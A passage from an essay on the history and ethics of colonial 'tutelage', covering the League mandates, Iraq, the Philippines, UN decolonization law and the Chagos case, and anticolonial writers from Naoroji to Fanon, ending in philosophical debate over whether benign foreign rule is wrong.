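After the First World War, the victors held Germany's former colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces as mandates under Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant, which the United Nations' *Question of Palestine* reprints. The article described the peoples of these territories as "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world. It called their well-being "a sacred trust of civilization" and made "advanced nations" their tutors on the League's behalf. The drafters wrote the gap, incapacity and trust premises into a treaty. They graded the territories by stage of development, and lawyers soon called the grades A, B and C.

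| Class | Territories | Powers of the ruling state, or mandatory | End of tutelage in Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Iraq, Syria and Lebanon, Palestine | Advice and assistance to nations provisionally recognized as independent | When they can stand alone |
| B | Most of German Africa | Full administration, with a ban on the slave trade and equal trade for League members | Not mentioned |
| C | South West Africa, Germany's Pacific islands | Rule under the mandatory's own laws, as part of its territory | Not mentioned |

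The wishes of the inhabitants were supposed to be a principal consideration in choosing the mandatory power for class A mandates. An American commission that toured Syria in 1919 reported strong opposition to France, and in March 1920 a congress in Damascus declared independence under the Emir Faisal. France took the mandate anyway, and its army drove Faisal out in July, before his government could show whether it was able to stand alone.

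The League did provide outside oversight, which the East India Company's subjects had never had. Each mandatory submitted a yearly report, and a Permanent Mandates Commission of experts questioned its officials and published the minutes. The experts never inspected a territory, and Stilz (2015) notes in *Decolonization and Self-Determination* that many were former colonial administrators. Lord Lugard, the British member, had governed Nigeria.

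Inhabitants could petition the Commission about how they were governed, but they had to send their petitions through the government they were complaining about. They also could not challenge the mandate itself. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twentieth Session* (1931) record that the chairman turned away a protest against French rule in Syria, sent by Syrian Arab associations in Buenos Aires, because its aim was incompatible with the Covenant and the mandate.

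In *The Guardians* (2015), the historian Susan Pedersen argues that League of Nations supervision did not make the mandates better governed than ordinary colonies, but did force governments to defend their conduct publicly in terms of the inhabitants' welfare. This gave their critics a standard to appeal to and an audience. In the introduction to his *Booked* interview with Pedersen, Shenk writes that the League's bureaucrats helped destroy the imperial order they set out to protect.

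### Iraq and the five conditions

Britain put down a large revolt in Iraq in 1920, made the exiled Faisal king there the next year, and governed through treaties with him. In 1929 it announced that it would recommend Iraq for League membership in 1932, which would end the mandate. The League's Council then asked the Commission what a territory must show before a mandate could end. Bentwich (1933), in *The Termination of the A Mandates*, lists the conditions its members agreed on:

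- a settled government that can keep essential services running
- the ability to maintain its territorial integrity and political independence
- the ability to keep the peace throughout its territory
- enough revenue for the normal needs of government
- laws and courts that give equal and regular justice to all

The new state also had to guarantee the rights of minorities, foreigners and missionaries, and honour the debts of the mandate period.

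Several existing members of the League would have failed this test. Ethiopia, a member since 1923, lost its independence to Italy in 1936. South Africa did not give its black majority equal justice, yet it held a mandate over South West Africa and was supposed to help the people there meet the standard.

Britain had some evidence that Iraqis were ready to govern themselves. Between 1920 and 1931 the number of senior British officials fell from 364 to 118, and the number of Indian ones from 2,035 to 36. Forty-six Iraqis had served as ministers. In 1930 the British high commissioner commented on only 9 per cent of the 450 resolutions the ministers sent him.

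The Commission doubted that this was enough. Pierre Orts, its Belgian member, thought Iraq's government looked sound from the outside but wanted to know whether only British support kept it standing. He pointed to petitions from Kurds, Assyrian Christians and other minorities who feared what would happen when the British left. Iraq's highest court had already deprived the Baha'is, a small religious community, of houses in Baghdad, in a judgment that even the British government considered unjust. William Rappard, from Switzerland, asked why the number of British judges was increasing if Iraq could stand alone.

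But the members had no way to check. Daniel van Rees, from the Netherlands, said that only Britain could take responsibility for the decision, because the Commission knew only what Britain had told it. According to Bentwich, they agreed that the guardian power's opinion must carry the greatest weight, which largely left the ruler to judge whether the territory it governed had met the League's test.

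Iraq joined the League in October 1932. In August 1933 its soldiers massacred Assyrian villagers in the north, killing at least several hundred and perhaps as many as three thousand. The massacre is strong evidence that Orts was right to worry, but weaker evidence for prolonging the mandate, since the British air force had itself bombed Kurdish and Arab villages to keep order. Someone had suggested to the Commission that a League representative live in Iraq and watch over the minorities. That would have addressed the danger directly without keeping the whole country under foreign rule, but the League never sent one.

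Rulers rarely insist that their subjects are ready for self-government while outsiders doubt it, but Britain had its own reasons for doing so in Iraq. Under a 1930 treaty it kept two air bases there for twenty-five years, and British investors kept their share of the oil. The Wilson Center's *Getting Out of Iraq in 1932*, which introduces a talk by Pedersen, adds that Britain escaped further irritating scrutiny from Geneva. Iraq was the only one of the fourteen mandates to become independent under the League. France signed a similar treaty with Syria in 1936, but its parliament never ratified it, and French troops left only in 1946. France probably stayed longer because it had more to lose by leaving, not because Syrians needed fourteen more years of tutelage than Iraqis.

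### The American promise

In the Jones Act of 1916, Congress gave Filipinos an elected senate and promised them independence once a stable government could be established. But it did not define a stable government or say who would recognize one. Francis Harrison, the governor-general, gave most government posts to Filipinos, and in December 1920 President Woodrow Wilson told Congress that they had met the condition.

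Three months later Warren Harding became president. He sent General Leonard Wood and Cameron Forbes, a former governor-general, to look again, and in October 1921 they reported that Filipinos needed time to master the powers they already had. They had some grounds for this, since the government-owned Philippine National Bank had lost a fortune on bad loans. But thousands of American banks failed in the 1920s, and nobody took those failures as evidence that states like Iowa were unfit to govern themselves. Harding appointed Wood governor-general, and Wood vetoed more than a hundred bills, compared with Harrison's five.

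Two administrations had thus applied the same words to the same people within a year and reached opposite conclusions. The Depression did more to end American rule than any finding about whether Filipinos were ready to govern themselves. Sugar, dairy and cottonseed producers wanted tariffs on Philippine goods, and trade unions wanted to keep Filipino workers out. In 1934 Congress passed the Tydings–McDuffie Act, which provided for ten years of self-government under an elected Filipino president, followed by independence. It also cut Filipino immigration to fifty people a year.

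The new law replaced the old law's condition for independence with a date. By 1946 the islands had been through a Japanese occupation, Manila was in ruins, and armed peasants were fighting landlords in central Luzon. Anyone judging whether the islands had a stable government could easily have asked for a delay, but the United States left on 4 July as the law required. It kept bases and trade privileges, but it left sooner than most empires did, which counts in favour of McKinley's promise to prepare Filipinos for self-government.

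### Why the ruler is a poor examiner

A ruler that judges its subjects ready to govern themselves gives up offices, revenue and military bases. If it wrongly judges them unready, it keeps all of these and the subjects bear the harm. This makes its judgement suspect, but even an honest official who cares about his subjects and his reputation will lean towards delay. If he leaves too early, a coup or a massacre may follow, and people will blame him. If he stays too long, nobody can prove it, because a people who have not governed themselves cannot show that they would have done it well.

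The ruler can also cause the incapacity it reports, as Kant's guardians did. All five of the League's conditions concern things that a mandatory power could run itself, such as the police, the treasury and the courts. A government that keeps the posts in these institutions for its own nationals can truthfully report that the inhabitants have no experience of them.

One remedy is to have a better judge of whether a people is ready. In 1945 the United Nations replaced the mandates with trusteeship, under a Trusteeship Council in which states that governed such territories had only half the seats. The Council sent missions to the territories and heard petitioners in person. But independent experts also guessed badly. In 1954 a visiting mission thought that Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, might govern itself in twenty to twenty-five years, and Britain objected that even this was unrealistically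 soon. Tanganyika became independent in 1961. South Africa refused to place South West Africa under trusteeship and held it until 1990.

Another remedy is a fixed deadline, which Congress adopted in 1934. When the United Nations returned Somalia to Italy as a trust territory, it limited Italian rule to ten years, and Italy left on time in 1960. Somalis then had nine years of elected government before an army coup, so a deadline does not ensure a good outcome, but it does stop the ruler from postponing independence.

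### The case for staying longer

Defenders of gradual withdrawal point to what happened when imperial powers left in a hurry. In India the last viceroy, Lord Mountbatten, brought independence forward by ten months to August 1947, and officials published the new border with Pakistan two days after independence. Estimates of the number killed in the partition violence range from about two hundred thousand to two million.

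The Congo is the usual example. In 1955 a Belgian professor, Jef Van Bilsen, proposed a thirty-year plan for its independence, and many Belgians thought him reckless. After riots in the capital in 1959, Belgium agreed to leave on 30 June 1960. Fewer than twenty Congolese had university degrees, and the army had no Congolese officers. The soldiers mutinied within a week of independence. Belgium sent troops, the mining province of Katanga seceded with Belgian help, and in January 1961 Katangan forces shot Patrice Lumumba, the elected prime minister, with Belgian officers present.

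Belgium had governed the Congo for fifty-two years, so it was responsible for the shortage of graduates and officers. A defender can accept this and still say that the Congolese would have suffered less if the training had started in 1960 and the Belgians had left in 1975. Belgium's responsibility for the shortage does not settle when it should have left. The argument is fair, but it depends on Belgium giving the Congolese, by 1975, the training it had avoided giving them for fifty years. Portugal did stay in Angola until 1975, and it left a country with few trained officials and a civil war already under way.

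The usual measures of readiness also do a poor job of predicting how well a country will govern itself. At independence in 1966, Botswana had about twenty-two university graduates and twelve kilometres of paved road. It has held regular elections ever since and had one of the fastest-growing economies in the world for decades. It was lucky to have diamonds, but it also had a working tradition of chiefs who answered to public assemblies. Britain had largely left that tradition alone, and counting graduates would not have revealed it.

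Rushed independence probably did lead to deaths in India and the Congo. But the case for delay is a prediction about risks, and it doesn't settle who should decide whether to take them. The Congolese delegates who negotiated with Belgium in January 1960 wanted an early date. In the Gold Coast, now Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah's party had adopted the motto that it preferred "self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity".

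### The end of the test

Nkrumah rejected the idea that outsiders should judge whether a people was ready to govern itself. "Who but a people themselves can say when they are prepared?" he asked the Gold Coast legislature in July 1953.

The political theorist Adom Getachew, in *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), argues that leaders like Nkrumah and Nnamdi Azikiwe of Nigeria reinvented self-determination, rather than claiming for Africans and Asians what Woodrow Wilson had promised Europeans, as the usual account holds. She argues that Wilson and the South African statesman Jan Smuts had fitted the principle to a racial hierarchy, in which some peoples would govern themselves and others would be kept under tutelage. Anticolonial leaders instead described empire as a form of slavery, so asking whether a people was ready for independence was like asking whether a slave was ready for freedom.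 They also expected powerful states to go on dominating new ones, so they tried to build regional federations and later demanded fairer rules for world trade. By their standard, Iraq was not fully independent in 1932, because Britain kept air bases there.

Getachew may overstate the break, since Egyptian, Indian and Korean nationalists all appealed to Wilson's words in 1919. But she is right that the change in the principle came from the colonies. According to *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1514*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev first proposed the subject, and forty-three African and Asian countries sponsored the text the Assembly adopted on 14 December 1960. Khrushchev was a poor advocate for it, having sent tanks into Hungary four years earlier.

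Paragraph 3 of the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960) forbids colonial powers to use a people's lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation as "a pretext for delaying independence". A colonial power could have replied that its reasons were sincere and therefore no pretext. Paragraph 5 makes that argument harder to sustain, because it calls for immediate steps to transfer all powers "without any conditions or reservations". The declaration passed by 89 votes to 0, with Australia, Belgium, Britain, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain and the United States abstaining.

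The Assembly kept one readiness test. In Resolution 1541, which it passed the next day, it let a territory choose union with another state only after reaching an advanced stage of self-government. The members evidently thought that, for a people still under its ruler's influence, choosing to stay was riskier than choosing to leave.

### How far it became law

General Assembly resolutions are normally recommendations. The International Court of Justice's *Separation of the Chagos (Advisory Opinion)* (2019) nevertheless held that this one declared a rule of customary law, which arises from what states do in the belief that they are obliged to do it. The judges noted that no state taking part in the vote had denied that peoples have a right to self-determination, and that some of those abstaining had objected only that the right would take time to put into effect. They quoted the demand for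 an immediate transfer of powers but not the paragraph on preparedness, so that paragraph's legal force rests on the rule as a whole.

Salam went further than his colleagues in *Declaration of Judge Salam*, holding that the resolution was binding because the Security Council had endorsed it. Two other judges complained in *Separation of the Chagos (Joint Decl.)* (2019) that the Court should have said whether self-determination is a rule that states may never set aside. Klabbers (2019) doubts that it can be such a rule in general, since one group's self-determination may undermine another's, but thinks the idea makes much better sense for decolonization. Despite the prohibition, the United Nations has governed territories itself, as it did in East Timor from 1999.

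The case concerned the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean, which Britain had governed as part of its colony of Mauritius. According to the Court's summary, *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius* (2019), the United States wanted a base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. In September 1965 the premier of Mauritius told British ministers that he preferred a lease. After that meeting the ministers concluded that they would have to detach the islands by force if he refused to give them up. Ten days later he agreed in principle to the detachment, and the next day Britain announced that it favoured independence for Mauritius. Between 1967 and 1973 Britain removed the islanders or prevented them from returning.

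By thirteen votes to one, the Court advised that the decolonization of Mauritius had not been lawfully completed and that Britain must end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. It reasoned that the ministers' agreement to detach the islands was not a free expression of the people's will because Mauritius was still under British authority. Any ruler that negotiates its own exit can demand concessions in return, as Britain did in Iraq and the United States did in the Philippines.

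The opinion was not binding, but in May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to transfer the islands to Mauritius and lease back Diego Garcia for ninety-nine years. Some Chagossians protested that neither government had given them a say. The Court had said that the right to decide belonged to the population of the whole colony, and had treated the islanders' return as a human rights issue for the General Assembly to address.

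## What did anticolonial thinkers object to in benevolent rule?

The United Nations ruled out unpreparedness as a pretext for delaying independence, but it did not explain what would be wrong with kind and competent foreign rule. Writers from the colonies had been working on that question since the 1870s. They agreed on little except that such rule should end.

### Naoroji's balance sheet

Naoroji accepted much more of the case for British rule than later nationalists did. In *The Benefits of British Rule*, a speech of 1871, he credited the British with suppressing widow-burning and infanticide, spreading education, keeping the peace and allowing a free press. But he also accused them of breaking promises to give Indians a share of the higher government posts, and he estimated that a "drain" of wealth to England had taken more than £500 million so far and was taking £12 million a year. He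 said Indians called the system "the knife of sugar", because it was smooth and sweet but still a knife.

Naoroji measured the drain of wealth from India to Britain mainly by comparing India's exports with its imports. Merchants bring their profits home as goods, so he expected a trading country to import somewhat more than it exports. India exported far more than it imported, year after year. The surplus covered payments for which India received no goods, such as British officials' savings and pensions and the cost of the India Office in London. According to The 1991 Project (2024), Naoroji believed that India lost as much as a quarter of its annual tax revenue to the drain, which left it short of capital and lowered already meagre wages. In *Poverty and Un-British Rule in India* (1901) he blamed the drain for famines.

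According to Patel's *Dadabhai Naoroji believed the Indian civil service was the reason*, Naoroji linked the size of the drain directly to the number of Britons running India. An Indian judge would have spent his salary and pension in India. Naoroji therefore wanted Indians to govern more of their own country, and he told his British audience he had no doubt that they would do justice once they understood what Indians wanted. He took the appeal to Parliament, where he sat as a Liberal from 1892 to 1895.

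Part of the money was interest on loans for the railways, which raised farm incomes. The economic historian Angus Maddison later put the drain at only about 1 per cent of India's national income. That is roughly compatible with a quarter of the taxes, because the government collected little of the national income in tax. But a drain of that size is unlikely to explain most of India's poverty, and it is too small to support Naoroji's claim, quoted in Live History India's *Naoroji's 'Drain of Wealth' Approach*, that impoverishment followed "wherever the East India Company acquired territory". The drain is better evidence against the trust premise, because British officials set their own salaries and pensions and charged them to taxpayers who could not refuse.

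Naoroji's accounts give no reason to object to a cheap and honest British government staffed by Indians. Gandhi did object to it.

### Gandhi and the tiger's nature

Mohandas Gandhi, then a lawyer campaigning for the rights of Indians in South Africa, wrote *Indian Home Rule* (1909), also known as *Hind Swaraj*, on the ship back from London. It is a dialogue between an "Editor", who gives Gandhi's views, and an impatient "Reader", who wants to drive out the British and give India its own army, navy and parliament, like Japan's. The Editor replies that this would be "English rule without the Englishman".

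Gandhi directly attacked the premise that Britain was more civilized than India. He thought modern civilization made bodily comfort the object of life and failed even to provide it, since factory workers lived worse than animals. He called it a disease and thought the English deserved sympathy for having caught it. The Gujarati word for civilization, he wrote, means "good conduct", and by that measure India had nothing to learn from anybody. He ranked civilizations by their morals and put India at the top, whereas James Mill had ranked them by their usefulness and put it near the bottom. UCLA's *Hind Swaraj* points out that Gandhi's target was modernity and not the West as such. The reading list in Gandhi's book supports this, since it includes Tolstoy, Ruskin and Thoreau alongside Naoroji and Dutt.

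Gandhi's ranking of Indian civilization above England's is hard to defend. When the Reader brings up child widows and the marriage of two-year-olds, the Editor answers that nobody mistakes these defects for Indian civilization. Gandhi thus treated India's vices as departures from its civilization, but England's as essential to it. B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit lawyer who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, had a much lower opinion of the villages Gandhi admired, and in 1948 he called the village "a sink of localism, a den of ignorance".

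Gandhi's argument about self-rule does not depend on the ranking. He claimed that Indians had given India to the English by buying the Company's goods and seeking its help against one another, and that they could therefore stop helping. For him, *swaraj*, or self-rule, began when people learned to rule themselves, and nobody else could give it to them. He thought British protection only made the weak weaker, and that if Indians would fight one another once the British left, it was better that they did. He adapted an English clergyman's remark that "anarchy under home rule were better than orderly foreign rule".

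This is a flat rejection of the permission premise, but it seems to conflict with another passage, where Gandhi says that patriotism means the welfare of the whole people and that he would bow his head to the English if he could secure that welfare through them. The passages are consistent only if welfare consists largely of self-mastery, which the English could not supply. In 1921 he wrote that India was "not ripe" for the *swaraj* of his book, and that he was working for the parliamentary kind that Indians wanted. He was applying his own test of readiness, but it gave the British no right to stay, because he did not think a foreign government could make a people ready.

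### Césaire on the colonizer

Aimé Césaire, a poet who represented the Caribbean island of Martinique in the French parliament, first published *Discourse on Colonialism* in 1950. He thought contact between civilizations was good, but he did not think colonization had been the best way to bring it about. He argued that colonization had worked "to decivilize the colonizer".

Césaire described how a colonizer eases his conscience by getting into the habit of seeing the other man as an animal, then gets used to treating him like one, and in the end becomes brutal himself. He quoted officers who conquered Algeria, among them Colonel de Montagnac, who wrote that he had heads cut off to banish the thoughts that sometimes besieged him. Diderot had blamed colonial cruelty on distance from home, but Césaire thought it came from holding people down, so the men who did it could bring it back to Europe.

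He believed it had already done so. Europeans, he wrote, had tolerated Nazism as long as it was applied only to non-European peoples, and could not forgive Hitler for using on white people the methods they had reserved for Arabs, Indians and Africans. To show that the ideas were older than Hitler, he quoted "We aspire not to equality but to domination" as if it were Hitler's, then revealed that its author was Ernest Renan, one of the most admired French scholars of the nineteenth century.

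This argument is strong as a charge of double standards, since French forces massacred thousands of Algerians around Sétif and Guelma in the weeks after Germany surrendered in May 1945. It is weaker as an explanation of fascism. Germany's extermination of the Herero and Nama in South West Africa between 1904 and 1908 is a plausible link between colonialism and fascism, but Britain had the largest empire and did not become fascist, and hatred of Jews had a long European history of its own.

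Césaire also disputed the premise that colonial rule benefited the colonized. He complained that his opponents threw "mileages of roads, canals, and railroad tracks" at his head. He replied that nobody knows what stage the colonies would have reached without Europe, that Japan had modernized without being occupied, and that Africans were asking for schools and ports while Europe refused them. Japan's example shows that modernization without conquest was possible, but not that it was likely elsewhere. Césaire overreached when he called the societies that Europe destroyed "democratic societies, always", since he had just mourned the Aztecs and the Incas, who were conquerors themselves. He was more careful when he wrote that Europe had grafted modern abuse onto ancient injustice and helped local tyrants rule more efficiently.

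### Fanon on manufactured inferiority

Frantz Fanon, also from Martinique, became a psychiatrist at an Algerian hospital in 1953 and later joined the Algerian independence movement. He answered the incapacity premise by arguing that colonial rule produces the inferiority it claims to cure.

Fanon's best evidence came from medicine, his own profession. In *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961) he described how the medical faculty in Algiers had taught for more than twenty years that Algerians were born idlers, liars and criminals. Algerian students learned this too, and one told him that it was hard to swallow but scientifically proved. Doctors had attributed the muscular stiffness of some patients to a peculiarity of the native nervous system. Fanon thought it was the posture of people refusing to cooperate. He explained "indolence" in the same way, arguing that it would be pathological for a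 peasant to work eagerly for his conquerors. He could not prove that refusal explained most of what the French saw. But if refusal and incapacity look alike from outside, a colonial official's report of incapacity is poor evidence for it.

During the Algerian war, the French army forced prisoners to repeat the paternalist argument for colonial rule. Fanon reported that in one type of camp, officials made captured intellectuals give talks on the merits of colonization, graded the talks, and used the grades to decide whom to release. In another, guards beat prisoners until they shouted that without France, Algeria would return to the Dark Ages.

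### Freedom as a gift

Fanon had asked earlier whether a master can free anyone. In *The Black Man and Hegel*, a section of his first book, *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952), he took up an idea from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. Hegel held that people become fully conscious of themselves only when others recognize them, and that they win this recognition by risking their lives. France had abolished slavery in its colonies by decree. Fanon wrote that the black man "did not fight for his freedom", so he went from one way of life to another without getting a different life, and still lived by his master's values.

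If a master frees a slave as a kindness, the slave's standing still depends on the master's good opinion. The argument does not need the example of Martinique, which is doubtful because slaves there rose in May 1848 and forced the governor to proclaim abolition before the decree arrived from Paris.

Mill also distrusted freedom that comes from outside, but because he predicted that it would not last. That prediction can fail, as it did in Botswana, which negotiated its independence without a war and remained stable. Fanon's claim is harder to test because it is about the relationship between ruler and ruled, so Botswana's stability would not refute it. Fanon also had in mind the peoples whom Mill had excluded from his argument about winning one's own freedom. If Fanon is right, the exit premise is doubtful even when the ruler keeps its promise, because a people that receives independence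 as a reward for progress is still accepting its ruler's judgment of that progress.

### Violence

By 1961 Fanon had concluded that only force would end colonial rule. In his chapter "Concerning Violence" he gave several reasons:

- Colonial government rests openly on force. In Europe, teachers and moralists stand between rulers and ruled, but in a colony the policeman and the soldier do.
- Colonial rule keeps a people divided by propping up chiefs and religious brotherhoods, and a common war unites it.
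- Fighting is "a cleansing force" for the individual, because it frees him from despair and from his sense of inferiority.
- People who have freed themselves will not let a leader set himself up as their liberator.

Gandhi had rejected this kind of reasoning half a century earlier. He compared means to a seed and ends to a tree. A man who wants a watch can fight for it, buy it or beg for it, and depending on which he does, the watch will be stolen property, his own property or a gift. In the same way, Gandhi argued, Indians who expelled the British by terror would get a government that ruled by terror.

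Hannah Arendt, the German-born political theorist, made a related objection in *On Violence* (1970). She distinguished power, which exists when people act together, from violence, which needs only weapons, and argued that violence can destroy power but cannot create it. She granted that danger makes comrades of soldiers, but thought this comradeship too short-lived to found a state on. She also noted that Fanon had more doubts about violence than his admirers did, and blamed Jean-Paul Sartre's preface for much of the glorification of violence.

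Fanon's casebook supports her. One of his patients, who had fought for his country's independence, suffered from insomnia and thoughts of suicide every year around the date when he had planted a bomb that killed ten people. Fanon's political prediction did badly in Algeria, where the independence movement won in 1962 and set up a one-party state, and the army seized power three years later. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often and led more often to democracy. Milder rulers may provoke fewer armed revolts, which would explain part of the difference. This evidence doesn't show that Algerians could have won by peaceful means, but it does undermine the claim that fighting made them better able to govern themselves afterwards.

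### Economic control and culture

Kwame Nkrumah led Ghana to independence in 1957, using strikes and boycotts that he modelled partly on Gandhi's. In *Neo-Colonialism* (1965) he argued that a state can be formally independent while outsiders direct its economy and, through it, its policy. He thought this was in one respect worse than colonial rule, because a colonial government had to defend its conduct to its own parliament, while foreign lenders and mining companies had "power without responsibility". Burke had likewise wanted to make the East India Company accountable. Nkrumah's remedy was a union of African states large enough to bargain.

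Foreign control does not explain all of Ghana's troubles. Nkrumah's own government paid cocoa farmers well below the world price and spent the difference on industry, some of it badly. Fanon made the narrower demand that Europe pay its former colonies reparations, as Germany was paying Israel, rather than give them charity. Charity would have preserved the idea that Europe was their benefactor.

Amílcar Cabral, an agronomist who led the war against Portugal in Guinea-Bissau, argued in his 1970 lecture *National Liberation and Culture* that foreigners can rule a people for long only by suppressing its culture, because a people that keeps its own ways of doing things keeps the means to resist. An empire that respected its subjects' culture would therefore undermine itself. This is a strong objection to Mill's tolerant kind of despotism, but it goes too far as a general law, since Britain governed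 northern Nigeria through its emirs for decades and strengthened them. Cabral did not want to preserve every custom. He expected the war to change village life, and his party required its elected village committees to include women.

The six writers agreed on much less than their common enemy suggests.

| Writer | Armed struggle | Modern technology | Standard for judging empire |
|---|---|---|---|
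| Naoroji | Relied on persuasion | Welcomed it | Britain's professed principles |
| Gandhi | Rejected it | Thought it harmful | Religion and self-mastery |
| Césaire | Not his subject in the *Discourse* | Welcomed it without occupation | Human rights, applied to everyone |
| Fanon | Thought it necessary | Wanted it on new terms | A humanism still to be made |
| Nkrumah | Turned to it after losing office | Wanted rapid industry | Pan-African socialism |
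| Cabral | Turned to it when peaceful protest failed | Wanted it | Progress, drawing on any culture |

Fanon and Césaire criticized how Europeans defined and applied universal values, but they did not reject such values. Fanon wrote that a colonized man who hears a speech about Western culture reaches for his knife, but *Fanon and Hegel on the Recognition of Humanity* finds in his first book a universal human condition and a right to demand human behaviour from others. He objected that Europeans preached these values while shooting people. Césaire called the European idea of human rights "narrow and fragmentary", which is a reason to widen it. A defender of empire therefore cannot dismiss these critics as relativists with no standard for calling a tyrant wrong.

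### Did independence prove the imperialists right?

The most damaging objection to the anticolonial case concerns what happened after independence, which defenders of empire could say they had predicted. According to the political scientists Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle, twenty-nine African countries had some form of single-party constitution in 1989. Nkrumah himself imprisoned opponents without trial and made Ghana a one-party state in 1964, two years before soldiers overthrew him.

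Fanon had predicted it too. According to The Elephant's *Sleeping Beauty and the Masses* (2025), the central concern of his last book was the society that would follow independence. In the chapter "The Pitfalls of National Consciousness", written when many African states were barely a year old, he described a new middle class of traders, lawyers and officials who owned no industry and wanted to take over the settlers' jobs. To them, nationalizing the economy meant transferring the settlers' unfair advantages to themselves. They would live as agents for foreign companies, and once the poor noticed, this class would need a single party, a beloved leader to calm the crowds, and an army with foreign advisers. He called the single party "the modern form of the dictatorship of the bourgeoisie".

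Fanon and the imperialists expected similar governments after independence, but the imperialists blamed the people's incapacity, while Fanon blamed a small, lazy and greedy class that colonial rule had kept out of industry. Later events fit his view better. By 1994 none of the twenty-nine countries still had a single-party constitution. Strikes and street protests had often forced the change, with help from foreign lenders and the end of the Cold War. Many of the new multiparty governments were also bad, but a people incapable of self-government would hardly have organized to demand more of it.

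Even if the imperialists had been right that colonized peoples could not govern themselves, they would have established only one of the six premises they needed. Colonial governments were autocracies too, and no Ghanaian could have voted out a British governor. A trustee removed for serving himself does not get his post back because his successor steals, though the victims then have a claim against the successor. Gandhi recognized this before independence. He thought many Indian princes were worse tyrants than the English, and said he would resist them just as much.

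People can also ask for an outside ruler. In 1974 voters on Mayotte chose to stay with France, while those on the other Comoro islands chose independence. The Mayotte voters' consent gave France a claim to govern them, so the vote does not support ruling people who have not agreed.

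## Is foreign rule wrong even when it benefits the ruled?

Gandhi objected even to good government by foreigners, but most complaints against the British in India were about bad government. To separate these objections, philosophers imagine a colony that foreign officials take over without asking its people and without killing anyone. The officials protect everyone's basic rights, take no profit, govern better than any of the local rivals for power would, and intend to leave once local politicians can do as well. The gap, incapacity, benefit, trust and exit premises all hold in this benign colony, so a critic can dispute only the permission premise.

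No empire was like this, and the example is not a defense of any of them. It is useful because it leaves out murder, torture and theft, which are wrong wherever they happen. If these were the only things wrong with colonialism, a ruler who gave them up would do nothing wrong by governing foreigners.

### When good government is enough

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan proposed a theory of legitimate government that would permit the benign colony. As Stilz summarizes it, a state may rule if it does a credible job of protecting the most basic human rights of everyone under its power, by means that themselves respect those rights. These rights include life, subsistence, fair trials and free expression. They don't always include a vote, because democracy may be out of reach or may endanger the other rights. A people gains a claim to independence only when its government persists in grave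 injustice. The benign colony's government commits no grave injustice, so its subjects have no claim to independence under this theory.

Buchanan adds that a state is illegitimate if it was created by unjustly destroying a legitimate one. This condition protects few of the peoples whom Europeans conquered. Stilz notes that most precolonial governments did not meet Buchanan's standard for protecting rights, and that Buchanan suggests disregarding usurpations before 1945. Buchanan's later work with Agrawal does not address whether benign foreign rule would be wrong.

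Stilz objects that Buchanan sees citizens only as "takers" of institutions, people who benefit from them, when they also want to be "makers". She gives the example of a university department that chooses its own staff. If the dean overruled its decision, she would feel disrespected even if he imposed the candidate she had voted for. The example shows that people can care about deciding as well as about the result, but not that this concern should ever outweigh good government. Stilz accepts that a committed follower of Buchanan could deny that benevolent colonialism is wrong.

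### A vote, or a share in making the state

Defenders of democracy answer that foreign rule is wrong because the colony's subjects cannot vote. A government that gives some adults a vote and refuses it to others treats the judgement of those it excludes as worth less. The philosopher Thomas Christiano adds that people whose opinions count for nothing may reasonably suspect that their interests count for little too. The objection holds even if the officials decide well. But it applies equally to a native king, so it gives no reason to object to foreign rule in particular.

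Stilz's own view, which she calls associative, starts from the fact that a state depends on most people willingly paying taxes, obeying the law and cooperating with officials, each expecting the others to do the same. She regards this as a joint activity, and when citizens value it, their state is something they have created together. She therefore holds that for rule to be legitimate, the state must protect basic rights, including the freedom to form and express political opinions, and its citizens must, by and large, affirm their cooperation. The benign colony protects these rights, but its subjects experience its institutions as something outsiders have forced on them.

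Not everyone feels this way about a state. Albert Einstein reportedly compared allegiance to a government with the relationship to a life insurance company, and someone like him would have no reason to resent a foreign government that served him better. Stilz concedes that the objections to a reformed empire would be much weaker if most people felt as Einstein did, but she predicts that most would protest. The history of anticolonial movements supports her, though less strongly than it seems, since those movements were resisting governments that also exploited their people.

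Moore (2016), in *Justice and Colonialism*, agrees that colonized people wanted a government they could see as theirs, but denies that this is a matter of individual freedom. She thinks they wanted institutions that reflected their collective identity, and that foreign rule disrespects that identity by implying that the group is unfit to govern itself, or is the wrong kind of group to do so. This explains why foreign rule offends people who gain from it. Her account is less convincing when the group really is unable to govern itself, as in the benign colony, because an accurate judgment need not be an insult.

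Moore's point about land does not have this weakness. A few immigrants change little, but a mass of settlers can take away an indigenous people's control over its rivers and hunting grounds without expelling anyone. A benign colony would therefore have to exclude mass settlement as well as profit. Moore complains that philosophers overlook this effect of settlement because they use "colonialism" for every kind of empire.

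### Imposed terms and lost authorship

The political theorist Lea Ypi, in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, objects to the way colonial rule begins. She develops Kant's idea that people may visit one another's countries and offer to deal with them:

1. Political groups that come into contact have a duty to set up fair institutions for their common affairs.
2. Institutions are fair only if both groups join in creating them as equals, and continue to have an equal say in them.
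3. A group that imposes institutions on another, however good they are, has denied it an equal part in creating them.
4. Colonial rule therefore wrongs the colonized even when it governs them well.

Ypi's argument does not require that the colonized own their land. She avoids that claim because Locke and the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel had used theories of land ownership to justify settling territory that hunters and herders seemed not to need. She thinks residents can be at fault for refusing a fair offer of association, but this does not justify using force against them. Similarly, if Lina ought to discuss terms with Susan and refuses, Susan still may not assault her to make her talk.

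Consent must also be informed. In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi (1840), the Māori chiefs ceded sovereignty over New Zealand to Queen Victoria. In the Māori text, they gave up only "the government over their land" and kept the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship. Ypi treats such differences as grounds for suspecting bad faith.

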